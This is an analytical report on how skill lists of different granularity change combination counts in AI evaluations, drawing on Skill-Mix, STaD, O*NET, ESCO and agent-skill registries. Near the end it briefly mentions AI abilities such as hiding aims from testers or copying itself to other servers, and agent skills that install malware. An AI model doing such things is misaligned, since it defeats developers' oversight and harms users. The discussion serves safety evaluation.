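Merging the 84 skills in pairs, so that "metaphor" and "simile" became "figurative comparison", for example, would leave 42 skills and only 111,930 sets of four. If the two skills in a pair never appeared in the same passage, each merged skill would have twice the average frequency of the two skills it replaced. The bound would rise by a factor of 2^5, or 32, at k = 5, and by a factor of 64 at k = 6. The criterion would require a score of 327% at k = 5, which is impossible, and 9.4% at k = 6, where GPT-4 scored 8%. GPT-4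 would fail at both if its scores stayed the same.

Merging skills might change both GPT-4's score and the average skill frequency. A model that has to show a merged skill can choose whichever half is easier, and at k = 6 GPT-4 would need to gain less than two percentage points to pass. Applying the 5% filter again after merging would also remove the most frequent new entries and so lower the average frequency. At k = 5, however, GPT-4 would fail if the average frequency rose by just over 3%, from 0.0144 to 0.0149.

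A finer list has the opposite effect. If each skill were split into two variants, each half as frequent, the bound at k = 4 would fall from 4.7 to 0.3, and a model would need a score of 44% to meet the criterion. GPT-4 scored 48% on sets of four, so it would pass if asking for specific variants did not lower its score, whereas the original list supports no conclusion at k = 4.

GPT-4 could fail the criterion without having copied its answers, because the bound is a maximum and counts every matching passage, even when several show the same combination.

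## Maths and scheduling problems sorted into 5, 10, 20 or 40 skills

Researchers compiled Skill-Mix's 101 named language skills by hand. A language model can also write such a list from the problems in a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), which makes it easy to produce several lists for the same problems and compare the counts. An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research did this in *STaD* with three benchmarks. ToT Arithmetic asks about dates, durations and schedules, GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and Math-Hard contains difficult competition problems.

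### From problems to named skills

In STaD (Scaffolded Task Design), a "teacher" model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, breaks each problem into steps and solves them. It then writes several easier versions of the problem, each revealing the answer to one more step. These versions show how much of this help, or scaffolding, a weaker model needs to succeed. An and colleagues kept a problem only if the teacher solved every version, which left 1,448 problems from ToT Arithmetic, 1,176 from GSM8K and 773 from Math-Hard.

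A clustering program groups similar problems and picks a typical one from each group. The teacher reads these problems with their steps and lists the skills needed to solve them. It then assigns every step of every problem to one skill on the list, or to "other" if none fits.

The researchers set N in advance by specifying in the prompt how many skills the teacher should list. Their prompts also influence k. In one, they ask for skills "granular enough that multiple skills may be needed to solve a single question". In another, they limit each problem to six steps, so a problem can rarely use more than six skills, though at least one GSM8K problem got seven steps.

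### Three problems on four lists

One ToT problem lists the hours when Brandon and Levi are free. The solver must work out how many half-hour meetings they could hold if each must start on the hour or half hour, and give the answer in JSON, a structured text format. The teacher splits this into four steps: find when both are free, work out the possible slots, count them, and format the answer.

On the five-skill list, the first three steps come under "duration arithmetic" and the last under "structured JSON reporting", so the problem uses two skills. On the ten-skill list, all four steps, including the formatting, come under a single entry for finding meeting slots. On the 20-skill and 40-skill lists, the problem uses three skills: finding overlaps, counting slots and producing JSON.

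A GSM8K problem asks how much Janet earns if her ducks lay 16 eggs a day and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. A Math-Hard problem asks for the smallest number at which a square-root expression is defined. For each list, the table shows how many different skills each problem uses and how many sets of that many skills the list allows.

| Problem | | 5 skills | 10 skills | 20 skills | 40 skills |
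|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Skills used | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| | Possible sets | 10 | 10 | 1,140 | 9,880 |
| Eggs | Skills used | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| | Possible sets | 10 | 120 | 4,845 | 91,390 |
| Square root | Skills used | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| | Possible sets | 5 | 120 | 190 | 780 |

The problems are the same in every column, but both N and k change. When someone splits every skill on a list into variants or components, the effect on k is known in advance. STaD's teacher instead writes a new list each time, so k can rise, fall or stay the same. When the list grew from 10 to 20 skills, k for the scheduling problem rose from one to three, so the count rose from 10 to 1,140. If k had stayed at one, the count would only have doubled. For the square-root problem, k fell from three to two, so the count rose by only about 60%.

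The egg problem has a k of four on the 40-skill list because the teacher's solution includes a redundant step. The third step subtracts the baking eggs, which leaves nine, and the fourth calculates how many eggs are left, which is again nine. The list has "sequential quantity tracking" for the third step and "determining remaining quantity after consumption and distribution" for the fourth. Merging these two skills would leave 39, of which the problem uses three, and the number of possible combinations would drop from 91,390 to 9,139. Elsewhere, An and colleagues describe the same problem in three steps: add up the eggs Janet uses, subtract them from 16, and multiply by the price.

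Real problems also use far fewer combinations than the formulas allow. Twenty skills in five steps can form 3.2 million sequences, but three sequences account for 167 of the 1,448 ToT problems. In GSM8K, which is sorted into 40 skills, the most common combination occurs in only 15 of 1,176 problems. An and colleagues attribute this to GSM8K's more varied problems, though the longer list of skills probably contributes too.

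### How An and colleagues chose a list

An and colleagues tried lists of 5, 10, 20 and 40 skills, each with 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 clusters, which gave 20 lists per benchmark. They compared the lists on how few steps fell under "other", how evenly the steps spread across the skills, whether the skills overlapped, and whether any seemed too broad or too specific. They chose 20 skills for ToT Arithmetic, 40 for GSM8K and 20 for Math-Hard, so the grade-school problems in GSM8K were sorted into twice as many skills as the competition problems in Math-Hard.

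The fourth criterion, readability, was a matter of judgment. For GSM8K, An and colleagues rejected lists of up to 20 skills as too coarse because, for example, "sequential quantity tracking" covered several steps. The 40-skill list also includes that skill, and it still covers two steps of the egg problem.

To measure overlap, the researchers scored how similar each pair of skills was in meaning, with 1 meaning identical, and counted the pairs that scored at least 0.78. No list of 20 or fewer skills had any such pairs. Among the 40-skill lists, they report that these pairs made up 38.5% of all pairs for ToT with 20 clusters, 12.8% for ToT with 40 clusters, and 13.5% for GSM8K with 10 clusters. The other 40-skill lists had none.

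These percentages are probably a hundred times too high. If 38.5% of pairs scored at least 0.78, they alone would account for the reported average of 0.30, and all the other pairs would have to score almost zero. A list of 40 skills has 780 pairs. Three pairs are 0.385% of that total and one is 0.128%, so one ToT list probably had three overlapping pairs and the other had one. Merging three pairs would reduce the number of three-skill sets from 9,880 to 7,770. This modest reduction is a weak reason to prefer a list of 20 skills, which has only 1,140 such sets.

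The similarity score can also miss entries that a reader might merge. By that score, no entries in the final GSM8K list overlap, but five of the 40 amount to multiplying a rate by a quantity. They cover unit rates, the cost of several items, the word "per", prices per pack, and earnings from hourly wages. Merging these five into one would leave 36 skills and 58,905 sets of four, about a third fewer sets. There is some support for merging at least unit rates and the cost of several items, because five of the six models that An and colleagues tested had scores on the two skills within nine percentage points of each other.

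### A correct grain or a convenient one?

None of the four criteria uses the models' scores. A list of skills can be balanced, readable and free of overlap even if a model does well on some steps under one skill and badly on others, a difference that a single test of that skill would miss. An and colleagues therefore chose a convenient level of detail, and choosing another would not have been a mistake.

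Convenience more explicitly shapes how skills are grouped in *AgenticDataBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data science. Its skill-extraction method merges skills until the number of top-level entries falls below a preset limit. It also restricts the size of each group so that the descriptions fit into a language model's input.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does use the scores. It arranges a benchmark's problems in a tree, with broad abilities at the top and a single problem at the end of each branch. The search for a model's weaknesses starts at the top and stops at an ability when the model does significantly worse than a chosen threshold on it and on all its sufficiently large subdivisions. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic, "algebra" is too broad and the search continues. The tree therefore has no single number of skills,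 and the right level of detail can differ between models. It also depends on the threshold and the number of problems, since small groups rarely give statistically significant results.

Predictive accuracy is another possible criterion, but it may not favour any particular number of skills. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to name the skills behind 9,523 problems from five benchmarks. They grouped the names into 50 to 500 skills and used each grouping to predict which problems 3,811 models would get right. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the predictions ranked the correct one higher about 72% of the time with either 50 or 500 skills. Fifty skills form 1,225 pairs and 500 form 124,750, so increasing the number of pairs about a hundredfold did not improve the predictions on this test. A longer list helped somewhat in choosing the best model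 for each problem, raising accuracy from 64.0% to 67.6%. Arda and colleagues chose 100 skills as a compromise between performance and readability.

N and k also fell together in their grouping. The language model was asked for two to four skill names per problem and gave an average of 2.9, producing 13,276 different names in total. Grouping these names into 100 skills lowered the average to 1.5 per problem, because several names for one problem often ended up in the same group. With k rounded to three before grouping and two after, the number of possible combinations falls from about 390 billion to 4,950.

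In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) also extracted skills from GSM8K. GPT-4 gave each of about 7,000 problems a single skill name, which produced around 500 names, and then grouped these into 22. Because each problem has only one skill, there are just 22 "combinations", compared with the 91,390 sets of four skills that can be drawn from STaD's list for the same benchmark. Some of the 22 entries combine skills themselves, such as "multiplication_and_addition". The list also contains "addition_and_multiplication", and at least three other pairs of entries are duplicates of this kind.

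Didolkar and colleagues judged their skill lists by whether they helped a model. For the MATH benchmark, GPT-4 reduced about 5,000 skill names to 117 skills. When the model was shown solved examples of the same skill before each problem, its accuracy was 53.9%, versus 50.3% with examples from the same broad topic, such as algebra. The skills are therefore useful for selecting examples, but a different list might be better for selecting tests.

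Merging duplicate skill names can increase the number of skills that meet a minimum frequency. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) collected 128,000 different skill names from 46,000 problems, but only 278 names applied to at least 100 problems. Merging near-identical names raised this number to 332, because some rare names reached the threshold once they were combined. The researchers also deliberately asked for several names per skill, from broad to narrow, so "visual recognition" and "treble clef recognition" can describe the same step.

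### When single-skill scores mislead

An and colleagues also compared single-skill scores with results on full problems, using six models of 2 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Granite families. These are far smaller and weaker than the leading models of 2026.

One group of 61 ToT problems requires unit conversion, arithmetic on durations (twice), another unit conversion and JSON output. The 8-billion-parameter Granite model beat the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each skill alone: 60% against 51% on unit conversion, 69% against 54% on durations, and 66% against 55% on JSON. But Granite solved 21% of the full problems without help, compared with Qwen's 46%, so ranking the two models by their single-skill scores would have put them in the wrong order.

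If success on each of the five steps were independent, Qwen's single-skill scores would predict that it solved about 4% of these 61 problems, and Granite's would predict 11%. Both models did better than that, whereas An and colleagues conclude that single-skill tests overestimate what models can do in combination. One likely reason for the better results is that each single-skill score averages over every step filed under that skill, and the steps in these problems may be easier than most.

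The single-step tests may also be faulty. On GSM8K, the six models scored 11% to 29% on "extracting quantitative data from narrative text", yet solved 78% to 94% of the full problems. Ten of the problems combine that skill with proportional reasoning and quantity tracking. Five models solved all ten, and the sixth solved nine. A model that cannot extract numbers from a story could not have solved these, so the low scores probably reflect how the isolated questions were worded or graded.

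Testing the same problem in parts and as a whole gives better evidence. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the "compositionality gap" as the share of cases in which a model gets both steps right separately but the combination wrong. Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such a gap in *AgentCoMa*, using questions that need one commonsense step and one calculation. For example, a garage contains a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and the model must say how many items are electrical. Across 61 models with up to 141 billion parameters, the median model solved both steps separately in nearly 75% of cases but solved only 42% of the combined questions. People without special training did about equally well on both, at 79% and 83%.

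Alazraki and colleagues found little or no gap on two older benchmarks, one whose steps are all factual and one whose steps are all mathematical. If that pattern held more widely, a tester could predict the results for many same-type combinations and concentrate on the mixed ones. With ten common-sense skills and ten mathematical ones, for instance, 100 of the 190 pairs would be mixed and still need testing, which is roughly half the work.

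Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, tested six models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on 354 maths problems. Each model solved every intermediate step in at least one of eight attempts, but never the whole problem, on between 33% and 48% of the problems, even when the prompt included the answers to those steps. Excluding likely grading errors, the range was 24% to 37%. These shares don't apply to maths problems in general, because the researchers selected problems on which one small model could do the steps but not the whole. Some of the remaining failures occurred because the list of steps was missing one.

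The clearest failures to combine steps seem to be rarer. The researchers gave a different 8-billion-parameter model 18 problems that they had classified as genuine failures of this kind, along with the intermediate answers. It solved 16 of them at least once. On one of the other two, it solved both steps separately in all eight attempts, then failed the full problem eight times even when given both answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved that problem in six of eight attempts with the same help.

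Whether a failure counts as a failure to combine skills also depends on how finely the skills are divided. Wang, Ma and colleagues count it as one only if the model can solve every step separately. A longer list of steps gives the model more chances to fail one, in which case the same wrong answer counts as a missing skill. Finer division can have the opposite effect with STaD's lists. If a model fails to schedule Brandon and Levi's meeting, the failure counts as a weakness in one skill under the ten-skill list, but as a failure on a combination of three under the 20-skill list.

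## Occupational task lists that count the same work at several levels

An and colleagues had a language model write their lists of maths and scheduling skills, and told it how many entries to include. Government agencies were listing what people do at work long before that, so that jobseekers, employers and careers advisers could use the same terms. Two of the largest lists are the US database O*NET (Occupational Information Network) and the European classification ESCO (European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations). Both describe work at several levels of detail, so N depends on the level chosen, even when the work is the same.

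### From 41 activities to 18,838 tasks

The US Department of Labor sponsors the O*NET database, which is updated every quarter. The current release, 31.0, lists 1,016 occupations and 18,838 task statements, which are short descriptions of duties.

According to O*NET's *Task Statements*, each task belongs to exactly one occupation. A task is "core" if it scores at least 67% for relevance to the occupation and averages at least 3.0 for importance. All other tasks are "supplemental".

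The database also has more general levels, partly because of complaints about its predecessor, the US Dictionary of Occupational Titles. *A Database for a Changing Economy* (National Research Council, 2010) recounts that the dictionary described each occupation's tasks separately, and that critics said it lacked a common language for comparing jobs. The database kept the occupation-specific tasks and added "detailed work activities", which many occupations can share.

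O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* assigns each detailed activity to only one intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity to only one general activity. For example, the detailed activities "Review art or design materials" and "Study details of musical compositions" share an intermediate activity, which belongs to the general activity "Getting Information".

O*NET's *Browse by Work Activities* sorts its 41 general activities into nine groups under four headings. The table shows how many sets of four entries each level allows.

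| Level | N | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|
| Headings | 4 | 1 |
| Groups | 9 | 126 |
| General work activities | 41 | 101,270 |
| Intermediate work activities | 332 | 497,123,935 |
| Detailed work activities | 2,087 | 788,187,032,395 |
| Task statements | 18,838 | 5,245,532,654,422,515 |

Counting tasks gives about 52 billion times as many sets as counting general activities. The previous release of O*NET, from May 2026, had 18,796 tasks. The August release, a routine update, added a net 42 tasks, which account for about 47 trillion of the sets in the last row. The numbers of intermediate and detailed activities did not change.

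Some of the growth at the lowest level comes from near-duplicates. O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records that an earlier release identified new drone-related tasks for 55 occupations. Each task can belong to only one occupation, so these tasks needed at least 55 entries, even if a surveyor and a farm manager fly the same drone in the same way.

The database also has entries that it calls skills, such as reading comprehension and negotiation. There are only 35 of these, and they form 52,360 sets of four.

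### Why k cannot stay at four

The table holds k at four on every level, but a real piece of work rarely uses the same number of entries on each. Suppose a theatre's safety adviser studies the set designs, reads the score to see when the fireworks go off, and then advises the crew. This uses three detailed activities, the two about art and music and "Advise others on health and safety issues". The first two share a parent, so the work uses only two intermediate activities. It also uses two general ones. The number of possible sets is therefore about 1.5 billion on the detailed level, 54,946 on the intermediate level and 820 on the general level. With k fixed at three, the intermediate and general figures would be about 6 million and 10,660.

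Each activity has only one parent, so k can only stay the same or fall as the list gets coarser. But k can rise when going from tasks to detailed activities, because O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* links each task to one or more detailed activities. It has 24,087 links, or about 1.3 per task, so four tasks would use about five detailed activities if none overlapped. Raising k from four to five at the detailed level multiplies the number of combinations by 417, to about 328 trillion.

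A longer list can give a smaller count of combinations. The task list is nine times as long as the list of detailed activities, but each task already bundles its activities together. A request to do one task uses a single item from the task list (k = 1), so there are only 18,838 possibilities. At the detailed level, the same request might use one or two activities, which allows about 2.2 million.

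The table also treats every finer level as a split into variants. Each intermediate activity has 6.3 detailed activities on average, and 6.3 to the fourth power is about 1,600, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between those two rows. Treating detailed activities as variants seems right for most jobs, since an art reviewer doesn't need to study musical scores. But the theatre adviser needs both, so for that job the same two entries are components. Whether a split produces variants or components can depend on the task.

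Most of the sets in the table also combine work that no single job includes. The 923 occupations with detailed data have about 20 tasks each. If every occupation had 20 tasks, and tasks could be combined only within an occupation, there would be about 4.5 million sets of four, roughly a billionth of the number in the last row. That restriction is probably too strict for AI models, because one user can ask for a mixture of legal, medical and programming work. But the comparison shows how much of the count comes from assuming that any task can be combined with any other.

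### ESCO and a third official list

Each skill entry in ESCO, which the European Commission maintains, has a preferred name, alternative names, a description, and links to the occupations for which the skill is essential or optional. The Commission's *Skills* lists 13,939 entries for version 1.2.0, in four branches: knowledge, language skills and knowledge, skills, and transversal skills (those useful in many kinds of work). The skills branch has eight groups, including "information skills", "management skills" and "constructing", according to the Commission's *skills* entry.

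These eight groups form 70 sets of four, while all 13,939 entries form about 1.6 quadrillion. The larger figure includes knowledge entries, which a list of procedures alone would leave out.

ESCO's hierarchy is partly based on O*NET. The European Commission says that ESCO's developers mapped O*NET's 332 intermediate activities to the second level of their hierarchy and used them, singly or in clusters, to make most of the third level. Similarity between the two classifications at those levels is therefore weak evidence that human work naturally divides that way.

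The UK has since produced its own list. Skills England's *UK Standard Skills Classification Development Report* describes 22 domains, 106 areas, 607 groups and 3,350 occupational skills. *The UK Standard Skills Classification* defines an occupational skill as a capability that lets somebody perform an occupational task competently, and links the skills to 22,583 such tasks. Three official lists of things called skills, or of skills and knowledge, give 52,360 sets of four in the US, about 5.2 trillion in the UK and about 1.6 quadrillion in the EU, although the three economies need much the same kinds of work.

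Editors can also change k. The European Commission's *ESCO v1.2.1*, a minor update from December 2025, neither added nor removed content, but it revised the skill links of occupations that had "excessive numbers of skills". Cutting an occupation's list from 60 skills to 30, for example, would reduce the number of possible four-skill sets from 487,635 to 27,405, even though the work would be the same.

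### Do language models divide skills as the experts do?

In *Automated Skill Decomposition Meets Expert Ontologies*, Le and Abel (2025) compared lists of skills generated by language models with a hierarchy built from ESCO and ROME, the French government's list of occupations and skills. They chose 288 broad skills that experts had divided into five to twelve narrower ones. They asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout, to divide the same skills into a specified number of parts.

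The first score measures similarity of meaning. A program pairs each of the model's entries with at most one of the experts' entries and rates how close the two are. The score combines precision (how well the model's list matches the experts') with recall (how much of the experts' list the model's list covers). A score of 1 is a perfect match.

The second score also depends on depth. The program looks anywhere below the broad skill for the entry closest to the model's answer, ignoring matches with a similarity below 0.78. The model gets full credit if that entry is one of the experts' direct subdivisions, half credit if it lies further down, and no credit if there is no match. In Le and Abel's example, the experts divide "data analysis" into five parts, one of which is "statistical modeling". A model gets half credit for "machine learning modeling", which the experts place below statistical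 modeling, and no credit for "Python scripting".

Without examples, the models scored between 0.39 and 0.49 for meaning, but only between 0.04 and 0.12 once depth counted. Le and Abel then showed them two or three other skills with the experts' subdivisions, which raised the depth score for five of the seven models. GPT-5 went from 0.043 to 0.073, and Llama 4 Scout had the best result, at 0.140. A model whose answers were all too deep could still score up to 0.5, so most answers must have earned no credit.

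The models may choose the right level more often than these results show, because an answer at the right level but in different words can fall below the 0.78 threshold and count as a complete miss. Le and Abel also fixed the number of parts in advance, so they did not test how finely the models would divide a skill on their own. Still, a researcher who replaces an expert list with a model's list should not expect the same entries or the same number of combinations.

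The experts' divisions are also uneven, and Le and Abel write that such lists often describe skills at "inconsistent depths". Among the skills in their combined hierarchy that have subdivisions, the median number of subdivisions is two, the mean is 7.3, and one skill has 270. Moving down one level can therefore double the number of entries in one area and multiply it by 270 in another. The hierarchy also has 20,822 parent–child links for 14,580 entries, so some entries must have more than one parent. Anyone who counted each place in the hierarchy as a separate skill would count those entries more than once.

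### How AI companies use the US list

Anthropic's Economic Index, launched in February 2025, starts from O*NET's task statements, its lowest level. A program matches conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to the closest tasks. The index doesn't sample tasks beforehand, because its purpose is to find out which tasks people use Claude for. Anthropic justified using tasks instead of whole occupations by saying that different jobs share tasks; for example, radiologists and security screeners both look for visual patterns. That reason fits O*NET's detailed work activities better, since each task statement belongs to one occupation and the same work would be listed separately for these two jobs.

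The choice of level also affects the results. The first report found that about 36% of occupations used Claude for at least a quarter of their tasks. An occupation that used it for four of 20 tasks would fall below that threshold. If an editor split one of those four into four smaller tasks, and people used Claude for all of them, the occupation would reach seven of 23, or 30%, and count towards the 36%.

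OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests how well models do professional work. OpenAI started from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP and used the task statements in O*NET to find the occupations in each whose work is mostly digital. From these, it chose the 44 that earn the most in total. Experienced professionals wrote 30 test tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, based on their own work. OpenAI made five per occupation public, for a total of 220.

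GDPval's tests are much larger than the official task statements. Experts took about seven hours on average to complete one, and a single test might involve reading several files, doing calculations and writing a report. Each test therefore combines several skills. At about 20 statements per occupation, the 44 occupations have some 900 task statements, so GDPval's 1,320 tests could cover each statement at least once. But there are about 213,000 possible sets of four statements from the same occupation. If every test used a different set, GDPval would cover 0.6% of them.

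As with Skill-Mix, that is enough to estimate an average, in this case of how well models do typical, well-paid work. But OpenAI selected occupations by total pay, and the danger of a capability has little to do with how much people earn by using it.

### What these lists offer a tester, and what they leave out

For measuring ordinary usefulness, the official lists have advantages over a list that an AI company writes itself. They are public, so outsiders can check the entries for duplicates, which they cannot do with most of Skill-Mix. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports that workers and occupational experts have supplied data on 912 occupations, so the entries describe work that people do. Government agencies wrote the lists for other purposes, so a company cannot easily adjust them to make its model look better or its tests look more complete.

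But updates can be slow. The same page announced in September 2026 that a future release would expand the list of working conditions from 57 entries to 81, adding entries such as remote work and digital collaboration. *Extracting ONET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) proposes using job advertisements to get more timely data. In July 2026, the Department of Labor asked the public for ideas on modernizing the database (NCDA, *U.S. DOL seeks input to inform modernization efforts for CareerOneStop and O*NET*, 2026).

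A bigger problem for safety testing is that employment services and AI evaluators need detail in different places. The _O*NET Work Activities Project Technical Report_ (Hansen, Norton and colleagues, 2014) describes revising the detailed activities to make them more useful for career exploration and human resources. At the general level, repairing electronic equipment and repairing mechanical equipment are separate activities, but "Working with Computers" covers both writing software and entering data. A model that can write malicious code and a model that can only fill in forms would both get credit for that entry. The lower levels separate programming from data entry, but employers' needs still determine which activities are described in detail.

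Evaluators who rely on the ratings can also miss tasks that matter for safety. A task that few workers in an occupation perform, such as switching off a safety system during repairs, could be classed as supplemental. An evaluator who tested only core tasks would then skip it, although rare tasks can be among the most dangerous.

Some dangerous abilities appear in the lists because people use them in legitimate jobs. Penetration testers, for instance, break into computer networks with the owner's permission. But the lists leave out abilities that no job requires, such as hiding one's aims from the developers running a test or copying oneself to another company's servers. Testing a model on every task in an occupational database could therefore fail to show whether it can do these things, which is one reason evaluators of dangerous capabilities start from threats instead of jobs.

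## Registries of agent skills: duplicate files and pairs that share capabilities

Registries are websites that list agent skills, the bundles of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an AI agent. People add a skill to a registry by publishing a file, whereas government agencies decide what goes into O*NET and ESCO. Anyone can look up the number of skills in a registry (N), unlike the "thousands of skills" in Arora and Goyal's theory.

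### One published file, one skill

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced a format in which each skill is a folder. The folder's main file begins with a name and a short description, followed by instructions for the task. Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills*, explain that an agent starts with only the names and descriptions of its available skills, and loads a skill's full instructions when a user's request matches that skill.

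Anthropic made the agent skills format an open standard in December 2025. In *Agent Skills*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". Registries don't track copying, so publishing a renamed copy of a file raises the number of skills, N, by one.

The number of skills, N, depends on the registry and the date. According to *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026), SkillsDirectory had 36,000 skills in May 2026 and LobeHub had 288,000. LobeHub had eight times as many skills, which allows about 4,096 times as many sets of four. Ling and colleagues found that another registry, skills.sh, grew from 2,179 skills on January 16, 2026 to 40,285 on February 5. In those 20 days, the number of possible pairs rose from 2.4 million to 811 million.

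Some collections define a skill differently. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a unit of practical knowledge, such as a best practice or a common pitfall. A language model wrote 114,565 of the library's 216,938 skills from 55,199 sources (journal articles, software documentation and forum posts). A single biology paper could yield four skills, one each on its research question, experiment, method and figures. If the model had written one skill per source, the library would have 157,572 skills and a little over a quarter as many possible sets of four skills.

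### How many of the files are copies

Duplicate files inflate the number of combinations far more than they inflate N. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied 137,470 files from the registry SkillsMP. They removed 20,016 byte-for-byte duplicates, which left 117,454 files.

Most copies are not exact, however. Zhu and colleagues adapted programmers' classification of copied code, which runs from near-verbatim copies to rewritten versions that do the same thing. One pair differed only by an added category line in a file of about 17,000 characters. In another, the second author had moved all the code into separate files and replaced much of the text with links, but left the original author's name in the description.

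To find such pairs, the researchers built a program, SkillReuse, that compares two files' descriptions, instructions and code separately. A statistical model then combines the results into a probability that one file is a clone of the other. In a test on 150 clone pairs and 150 other pairs, the program found 139 of the clones and wrongly flagged seven of the others. It grouped the whole collection of 137,470 files into 56,043 "concepts".

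That divides N by 2.45. The number of pairs falls by a factor of about 6, from 9.4 billion to 1.6 billion, and the number of four-skill sets falls by a factor of about 36. Removing only exact duplicates would divide the number of four-skill sets by 1.9.

Zhu and colleagues call the 2.45 figure conservative because they required a high score before counting two files as clones. But they then grouped the files loosely, putting them into one concept whenever a chain of clones connected them, so the first and last files in a chain could have little in common. The largest concept contains 61,651 files, or 45% of the collection. Those files form 1.9 billion pairs, but the program found only 1.06 million clone pairs in the whole collection, so at most about one in 1,800 pairs within this concept can be a clone pair.

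These 61,651 files are very unlikely to all be versions of one skill. This matters for the total because merging them accounts for 76% of the entries that the program treated as redundant. The other concepts with more than one file have 2.9 files on average. If the files in this largest concept had the same amount of duplication, there would be about 77,000 concepts, and the number of four-skill sets would fall by a factor of ten. The researchers warn that small changes in the required score can merge whole groups, which makes this the least stable of their results.

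### Other rules, other totals

Ling and colleagues used a simpler rule, treating two skills as duplicates if their names matched, ignoring capitalization and special characters. By this rule, 46.3% of the 40,285 skills on skills.sh shared a name with at least one other. Fewer than 46.3% are surplus, because one skill of each name would remain. Their figures for how often names recur imply about 27,000 different names.

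Matching skills by name can produce false matches and miss real duplicates. Two skills called "code-review" might check for different problems, and a third with another name might do the same job as one of them. The researchers also tried comparing the meanings of names and descriptions, but the descriptions were often too short and formulaic to distinguish duplicates from loosely related skills.

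Sha and colleagues had the same difficulty. By their main measure, two skills are near-duplicates if they share at least 80% of the overlapping five-word sequences that appear in either. This put 11.5% of their library into groups of near-duplicates. Nearly all of these came from public code repositories, where one skill for editing presentations appeared 41 times. The skills that the language model wrote had almost no near-duplicates, but this measure cannot detect paraphrases.

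They then tried seven programs that turn a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers. With the same similarity cutoff, the programs flagged between 49% and 93% of skills as near-duplicates. Removing every flagged skill would divide the number of four-skill sets by about 15 at 49% and by about 42,000 at 93%. When the researchers inspected pairs with high similarity scores, they found different skills on related topics, so they rejected all seven results.

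*SkillRet* (Kang, Cho and Kim, 2026) started with 22,795 skills from claude-plugins.dev and kept 17,810. Only about half of the removed skills were duplicates. Most of the rest were not in English or had unsuitable licences. The table leaves out these other removals and shows how each rule changes the count.

| Collection | Two files count as one skill if | Before | After | Sets of four divided by |
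|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsMP | they are identical | 137,470 | 117,454 | 1.9 |
| SkillsMP | a chain of clones connects them | 137,470 | 56,043 | 36 |
| skills.sh | their names match | 40,285 | about 27,000 | about 5 |
| SkillCenter | they share 80% of five-word sequences | 216,938 | at least 191,950 | at most 1.6 |
| claude-plugins.dev | their text, or name and description, match | 20,224 | 17,810 | 1.7 |

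The collections differ, so the table doesn't show which rule is strictest. Even after the largest reduction, the 56,043 remaining concepts form about 4 × 10^17 sets of four.

For part of their collection, Kang and colleagues also used a rule based on what skills do. They picked out pairs of skills with similar text and asked GPT-5.5 to read both files and judge whether one could replace the other. They had already removed exact duplicates, and this clean-up reduced the remaining pool from 6,660 skills to 6,006. Of these rules, this one is probably closest to what a user would mean by "the same skill".

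### Copies can differ in what makes them dangerous

A safety tester would merge skills for a different reason, so that a test of one file covers the others. But a test of one clone often wouldn't cover another. Zhu and colleagues searched their collection for six kinds of security-relevant code, such as passwords written into a program, and found it in 938 skills. Those skills had 16,587 links to clones, but only 16% of the links led to a file with the same kind of code.

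They also found 22 skills that install known malware. The most similar skills in the collection usually had the same legitimate instructions without the malware, so a tester who grouped similar skills together and tested only a harmless one would miss the malicious ones.

*The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) proposes comparing skills component by component and labeling two skills as clones if they differ only in their tools. This seems reasonable for tracing who copied whom, but if only one of the two has a tool that can access the internet, they can pose very different risks when an agent also has a skill that reads private files.

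### Thirteen actions and fourteen objects

Testers can describe each file with a few labels and count combinations of labels instead of merging files. Kang and colleagues had a language model read the names and descriptions of all 17,810 skills and propose categories for what a skill does, what it acts on and which field it belongs to. The model produced 13 actions (such as "debug" and "deploy"), 14 objects (such as "database" and "documentation") and 13 domains (such as "mobile" and "security"). As with the lists of maths skills, the researchers had largely decided in advance how fine the categories would be, because their prompt asked for roughly 8 to 15 of each kind.

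Classifying skills by action and object gives 182 possible types, and the 44 most common cover 80% of the collection. The 17,810 files form about 159 million pairs, and in about 65% of those pairs, both files belong to these 44 types. The 44 types form only 990 pairs, counting each type paired with itself, so a tester could cover most file pairs with 990 tests if skills of the same type behaved alike.

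Skills that share capability labels probably don't behave alike. Kang and colleagues found the labels too crude even for sorting skills by topic. One skill labelled "implement", "content" and "business operations" would have gone under software engineering, although it was for planning marketing campaigns. The labels also give little information about risk, since "configure infrastructure" could describe a skill that only suggests settings or one that changes them on a live server.

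The same study gives some information about k. For its test questions, the researchers drew one, two or three skills at random, with equal probability, and asked a model to write a realistic request that needed all of them. The model could reject combinations that made no sense, and later checks removed some of the requests it wrote. Of the remaining requests, 46% needed one skill, 40% needed two and 13% needed three. One likely reason is that three random skills seldom belong in the same request. However, a second model, which wrote the training questions, produced equal shares of one-, two- and three-skill requests.

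### Eight capabilities and ten forbidden patterns

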